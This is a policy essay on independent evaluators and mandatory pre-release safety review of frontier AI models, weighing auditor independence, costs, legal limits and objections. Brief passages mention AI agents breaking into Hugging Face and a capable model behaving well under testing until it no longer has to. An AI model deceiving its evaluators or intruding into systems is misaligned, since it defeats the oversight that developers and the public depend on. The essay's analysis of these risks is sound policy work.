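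Apollo's rules for using what employees say are stricter. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the records, but otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes, but it makes conversations less useful when records are missing.

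Employees may also be afraid to start such a conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, few employees would want the company to know they had a concern.

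Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

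In its pilot at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and it can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's, since its findings on the inner workings of models are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that refuses fees may still have owners who hope to sell it to the company it evaluates, so a test of independence should consider possible future payments as well as current ones.

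*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and security researchers often give software companies about 90 days to fix a flaw. But without a fixed limit, a company could delay a report until the model had been replaced and nobody cared about the result.

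### Standards for an audit

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare terms that now appear in separate announcements and contracts.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check a company continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Transluce's six weeks would probably fall near the bottom. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper, but METR still depends on Anthropic to be honest about what it shows.

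A scale like this would be useful in a law because a requirement to hire an "independent auditor" could otherwise mean almost anything. Congress could require a low level for most covered models and a higher level for those with the most dangerous capabilities.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. So an auditor's approval would rest on private judgment, and other researchers couldn't help improve the methods.

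The objection is stronger for some audits than for others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised or monitored all of its agents. But an auditor who judges that a model is safe overall could be honest and still be wrong, so for that judgment the right to publish evidence may matter more than anything else on the list.

### What happened when companies chose their own auditors

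The best evidence about choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 factories. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

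Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

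The factories with the new auditors also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

Credit ratings provide better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared bonds that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers,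 its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid agencies to rate securities built from thousands of home loans, and could switch to a more generous agency. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Payment was only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

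In 2010, the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to these securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and issuers continued to choose who rated their securities.

### The Boeing employees who worked for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't inspect every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to certify parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had plenty of expertise and could see far more than an outside evaluator could, but Boeing paid them.

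Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had called the outcome catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew about this result, and it found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

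The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorized employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In late 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who do this work and strengthened the rules against interfering with them.

The case illustrates the risk of making outside evaluators too much like employees. METR's staff at Anthropic aren't on the company's payroll, but they share its offices and tools, and may come to share its assumptions. Some may hope to work there. OpenAI's agreements include rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period, and American bank regulators limit how long one person can lead the examination of a large bank. These measures seem worth copying.

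### What carries over to AI?

Central payment carries over to AI most easily. If developers paid into a common fund, an evaluator wouldn't lose money by writing an unwelcome report. That protection matters more in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but an evaluator paid equally by all five leading developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Assigning evaluators is harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories that needed much the same measurements, but in AI only two or three groups may be able to test for a particular danger, and each may need weeks to learn a company's systems. Random assignment among so few groups would sometimes send the wrong experts or a group that was already busy. A government office could instead choose among qualified groups and change them every few years, which would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient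 one.

Outside evaluators are in severely short supply. METR lists about 25 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic are about a quarter of the total. METR is also assessing OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could leave the same danger undetected at both companies. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that some tests need infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major developers. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further at first, though steady funding could attract more people over time.

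Repeat measurements would need to be more frequent for AI evaluations than they were in Gujarat. If a second team checked one report in five, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰), while an evaluator who falsified one report on a frontier model would have an 80% chance. Because there are so few frontier models, a second team could check at least part of every important evaluation.

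The second team would also need the same access. Only the developer can provide an unreleased model with its safeguards off, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure smoke from a chimney. Two teams that disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer also have no instrument they can use to settle it.

### Independence from the president

A federal evaluator may be independent of AI companies and still depend on the president, as the dispute over CAISSI's reporting to the White House illustrates. Congress has traditionally limited this dependence through removal protection, which lets a president dismiss the head of an agency only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty, and not over a policy disagreement.

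The Supreme Court upheld this protection from removal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but later limited it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court held that Congress couldn't protect the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency, and described the 1935 case as an exception for expert bodies with several members that "do not wield substantial executive power". An FDA-style AI agency with one head therefore couldn't count on removal protection, because blocking products from the market is a substantial executive power.

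*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns agencies led by several commissioners. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner of the FTC, without accusing her of misconduct. Lower courts ordered her reinstated, but in September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. It heard arguments in December 2025.

The case raises two questions that matter for a new AI commission. The first is whether the 1935 decision should survive. If the president can remove such commissioners at will, a president could dismiss anyone who held back a favored company's model, even if the commission had staggered terms and members from both parties. The second is whether a court can return a dismissed official to office. If it can't, a commissioner who won her case might receive only back pay, while the president's replacement made the decisions.

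Even a valid protection against dismissal can fail in practice if the courts are slow. Slaughter was out of office for most of the nine months between her dismissal and the argument. A developer can release several frontier models in that time, so the important decisions might be made before a commissioner returned.

Congress could therefore separate testing from the power to block a release. A commission that only tested models and published its findings would have the best case for removal protection under *Seila Law*, though it could lose even that protection if the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision. An official whom the president can dismiss would decide whether to block a model, but would have to respond in writing to the commission's findings.

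Private evaluators offer another kind of protection because the president can't dismiss them. But if a federal office licenses or assigns them, the president can put pressure on that office. An industry-funded body under a federal supervisor is open to the same pressure. A law could require the office to give reasons for revoking a license and let the evaluator challenge the decision in court. It could also let evaluators publish their findings, except classified details, without the office's approval after a fixed number of days, so that dismissing an official would not keep a bad result secret.

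## What would mandatory review cost, and who objects?

Suppose a mandatory review delays a new model by 30 days, and each day of delay costs society $50 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and that the review has a 30% chance of preventing that harm. The expected gain is 1% × 30% × $500 billion, or $1.5 billion, so the review breaks even.

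These numbers are only illustrative. The table changes one of them at a time.

| What changes | Cost | Expected gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Even |
| **A day's delay costs $10 million** | $0.3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion better off |
| **The review takes 90 days** | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion worse off |
| **The review prevents 60% of disasters** | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion better off |
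| **The possible harm is $50 billion** | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.35 billion worse off |
| **The chance of disaster is 0.1%** | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.35 billion worse off |
| **The chance of disaster is 5%** | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $6 billion better off |
| **Testers wrongly hold one harmless model in ten for 60 more days** | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion worse off |

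People could reasonably disagree about the daily cost by a factor of ten, partly because customers can use an older model or a rival's while they wait. They disagree far more about the chance of disaster, which probably explains most of the division between supporters and opponents. Someone who puts that chance at one in 100,000 would value the review at $1.5 million, far less than it costs, while someone who puts it at 10% would value it at $15 billion.

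If companies released 20 models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18% a year. At 0.1% per model, it would be about 2%, and reviewing all 20 would cost $30 billion for an expected gain of $3 billion. If two of the 20 models carried all of that risk, reviewing only those two would cost $3 billion for the same gain. So even people who are quite worried have a reason to want selective review.

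Companies also have a reason to want an early review. If the testers can do 25 of their 30 days' work while the company is still preparing the release, the delay is only five days and costs $250 million. The review then breaks even if the chance of disaster is about 0.17%.

### What the published estimates cover

There seems to be no public estimate of what a full outside safety review of a 2026 frontier model would cost or how many evaluators it would need. The available figures cover only parts of such a review.

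The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a strict early draft of the EU's rules would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. That total covers extra internal tests by five staff over about five months, about €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for paperwork. The percentage is misleadingly low because the investment includes chips that the company can reuse for later models. The Future Society also wanted stricter rules. Its budget for outside evaluation wouldn't pay for one new set of the long tasks that testers now need.

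A US rule proposed in 2024 would have required developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter, but not to undergo outside tests. Officials expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that three business groups called this a serious underestimate. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year burden per company and got answers from 280 to 1,140 hours. Those answers are weak evidence, but even the highest is less than one employee's working year.

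On the government's side, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of the federal testing center, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. If the center spent its whole annual budget on 20 models, each would cost about $3–8 million. That is several times what the existing center could spend per model today, but well under 1% of the $1.5 billion that a 30-day delay costs in the example. Saving money on testers would therefore be a bad trade if it made companies wait longer.

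Reviews can easily take longer than 30 days. Brundage and colleagues expect the most limited of their four levels of audit to take a few weeks to a few months. The next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, takes months at least. That audit could avoid delaying a release only if the auditors were already inside the company.

Actual investigations have been much smaller. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved.

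Companies also worry that review would expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could manage with less access to a model's inner workings if they had more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied all three resources. Data and computing power mattered more than inside access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but inside access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. The models in both experiments were small, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. They suggest that a company can bargain over access in some audits, but not when the auditor has to consider whether the company is cheating.

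### Lost benefits

The White House itself worried about delay. In May 2026, it postponed signing the executive order on voluntary review over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In the example, the later cut from 90 days to 30 saves $3 billion per model.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic, which supports a federal power to block models. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic said officials had apparently acted on a report of one way to get past the safeguards. The company said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report demonstrated, and that security teams used the same abilities every day to protect their systems. It argued that applying this standard to every company would "essentially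 halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic announced on June 30, 18 days after the directive, that the government had relaxed the restrictions. At $50 million a day, an interruption of that length would cost $900 million. Anthropic's account isn't neutral, because it was defending its own product, but if it was right about GPT-5.5, the block protected hardly anyone.

But the same fact weakens the complaint that a delay hurts defenders. If GPT-5.5 could do the work, security teams lost little because they could switch to it. A delay hurts defenders most when no other model can do what the delayed one can, which is also when a review is most useful.

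Staged access is better than giving access to everyone or no one. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again before it lifted the other restrictions (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A review law could likewise give hospitals, banks and security firms early access while the testers finished their work. This would help with computer security in particular, but it would do less for a medical researcher whose work had nothing to do with the danger under review.

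### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry turns its regulator to its own advantage. Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that it can easily follow and its competitors can't. He said a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and would leave models in long queues (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

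There is good reason to think mandatory review would favor large AI companies. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would demand, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Even The Future Society, a group that favors regulation, put compliance costs at 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and 1.34% for one trained with 10²⁴, a share about 19 times as large. Drug regulation had a similar effect, with large firms coming to dominate the development of new drugs.

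Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Under the size thresholds in its framework, a startup with $50 million in funding would have nothing to comply with.

With these thresholds, I think most of the objection no longer applies to small startups. It is stronger for a company about to cross them, which would have to build a compliance department just as it began to compete with Anthropic. The regulator could help by publishing its methods and paying for the company's first review. Large open-source developers have a different problem, because they would be covered but couldn't promise to monitor or withdraw their models.

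Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison somewhat understates the risk. A cook can open a restaurant with a modest loan, but the cost of computing power already limits frontier AI development to a handful of companies, so losing even one to a badly designed rule would matter. That cost also means regulation can't be the main cause of the concentration that Sacks fears.

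### China and other countries

Sacks also argues that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". China's own pre-launch check mostly covers forbidden content, so he is right that the constraints differ.

The effect of a mandatory review on American companies' lead depends on whether it delays release or internal use. Suppose they are six months ahead and every new model waits 30 days before release. Researchers can keep building the next model during the wait, so the lead in products on sale shrinks to about five months and stays there. A review before internal use could shrink the lead further because the delays could add up. If a company needed each model to build the next, 30-day waits for six models in a row would erase the whole six-month lead.

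The wait might slow China too. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and Goyal and colleagues note that ordinary paid access is enough to do it. Chinese companies can't distill a model until they have access to it. This benefit disappears if the review gives careless partners early access. The wait also wouldn't stop Chinese developers from making their own discoveries.

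Kahn adds that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks safety rules always make a country lose a race, though governments controlled nuclear material from the start, and private companies make AI. The disagreement is about how long a review would take, because a two-year review could well mean conceding the race, while a 30-day review is hard to describe that way.

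American restrictions can also drive away customers in friendly countries. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that the June directive showed allies how suddenly Washington could cut off their access to AI, and prompted discussions of alternatives in many capitals. In August, Kahn relayed a Financial Times report that the British government was studying what it would cost the country to lose access to the best American models. The study was partly a response to the June episode.

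This is strong evidence against unpredictable bans that single out foreigners, but weaker evidence against a safety review that treats all users alike. A British hospital might prefer a supplier whose models arrive a month later but don't suddenly become unavailable.

### Who would control the power to block?

A president could use a safety law to punish a company for its politics, and the June directive makes this easy to imagine. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues that Anthropic should have expected trouble regardless of what the law allowed, because the administration saw it as a political enemy that supported Democratic candidates.

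In reactions collected by Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and suspected them of using the law against people they disliked. Another called the directive an AI licensing regime "arriving through the back door". When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a standard too vague for any developer to test a model against.

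The administration said it feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards. That may have been its real motive, but the public record doesn't show whether it was. This is a problem, because a fair process would have produced written reasons that outsiders could check.

The reply is that the government can already block a model, and a statute could restrain that power. Lawfare thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its export control regulations, and finds that legal basis at least plausible on its face. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a proper law, officials will keep resorting to such "ad hoc legal contortions."

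Anthropic suggests requiring a regulator to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard, and forbidding it to treat a company better or worse for unrelated reasons. Had this rule applied in June, officials would have had to explain why they restricted Fable but not GPT-5.5, and a judge could have compared the two models' test results.

But if Congress created a fair review and left export controls as they are, an official who lost under the new procedure could use export controls instead. People who fear political misuse therefore have good reason to oppose a review law, even one with excellent safeguards, unless it includes a clause like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, which made its own emergency procedure the only one officials could use.

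### Is publishing a model a form of speech?

American courts are very suspicious of rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged export rules that required a license to publish the source code of an encryption program online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges agreed that the code was speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

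A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could make the same argument. Its opponents would probably cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Weights are long lists of numbers that people run but seldom read, so this reasoning seems to fit them better than source code.

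Whether mandatory review is constitutional would depend on its design. A test of whether a model can break into a network concerns what the model does, while a test of its political opinions would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. An FDA-style agency puts that burden on the company. If courts applied *Freedman* to model weights, Congress might have to settle for a short automatic delay, after which the agency would need a court order to block the release.

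The First Amendment objection is much weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company is selling a service rather than publishing something others can copy. It still has some force because the service produces text. No Supreme Court decision settles how the First Amendment applies to a safety license for a frontier model, so the first company that a regulator blocked would probably raise the objection.

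### Are existing laws enough?

By default, Lorica would govern AI with the laws that already cover each industry, so medical regulators would oversee AI in hospitals and financial regulators would oversee it in banks. A bank examiner understands lending much better than a new AI agency would, and a harmless use of a model wouldn't be delayed because someone else might use the same model to attack a power grid.

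Relying on existing law works less well when nobody in a regulated industry caused the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, weren't working in a regulated field such as medicine or lending. The main American law against hacking punishes people who access computers intentionally, so it fits poorly when an agent breaks in and nobody at the company meant it to.

Liability could fill some of this gap, but Lorica sees two difficulties. When an AI product hurts someone, a court may struggle to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the business that used it. Insurers could be required to cover the damage, but they have little past data for setting a price. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster.

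Liability still affects how much a review is worth. Suppose a review would prevent 30% of disasters, but fear of lawsuits would already have prevented half of those. The review then prevents only an additional 15%, and the chance of disaster at which it breaks even doubles to 2%. Supporters of review often credit it with every disaster it might prevent, including those that liability would have prevented anyway.

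Independent testing and liability can also support each other. Independent tests would give insurers some of the data they lack and give a victim's lawyer a record of what the company knew. Anthropic's framework would not let a developer escape liability by complying with the federal rules. That seems right to me, because a company that expected passing the tests to protect it in court would have less reason to look for problems the testers missed.

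### Would a review make people too confident?

Some people oppose mandatory review because they think it would do too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. On this view, a pre-release test comes too late and gives false reassurance, because a sufficiently capable model could behave well until it no longer had to, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

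The weakness of present tests partly supports the objectors. In the opening example, a review that prevents 30% of disasters reduces the risk from 1% to 0.7%. But if the company relaxed its own precautions because it expected the testers to catch its mistakes, and the risk before review rose to 1.43%, the review would only bring it back to about 1%. Approval could also persuade hospitals or power companies to trust a model with more than they otherwise would.

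Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, shares the worry about timing but does not call for a halt. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that tests just before release could be rushed because of pressure to finish quickly. She would prefer regular checks, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. These would also cover models that the company never releases, and would cause little delay.

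A pause would prevent more disasters than a review if everyone observed it, but it would cost far more. Holding back a single model for a year would cost $18 billion at the example's daily rate. Someone who expects human extinction would consider that cost trivial, and they would be correct if they are right about the risk. Their opponents mostly reject that estimate of the risk, as they do when the proposal is a review.

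A pause is also hard to define and enforce. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to repair a training system, or only an agent that runs its own experiments. A ban in one country could leave developers elsewhere free to continue. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* concludes that a binding standard, with an outside audit and the power to block a release, is more practical than a pause.

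Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. Supporters of a pause can fairly answer that by then it may be too late to start negotiating one. They could still support a review that examined the companies' internal work, as long as passing it was never described as proof of safety. Any future pause would need inspectors who knew how the companies trained their models and could tell whether the training had stopped.
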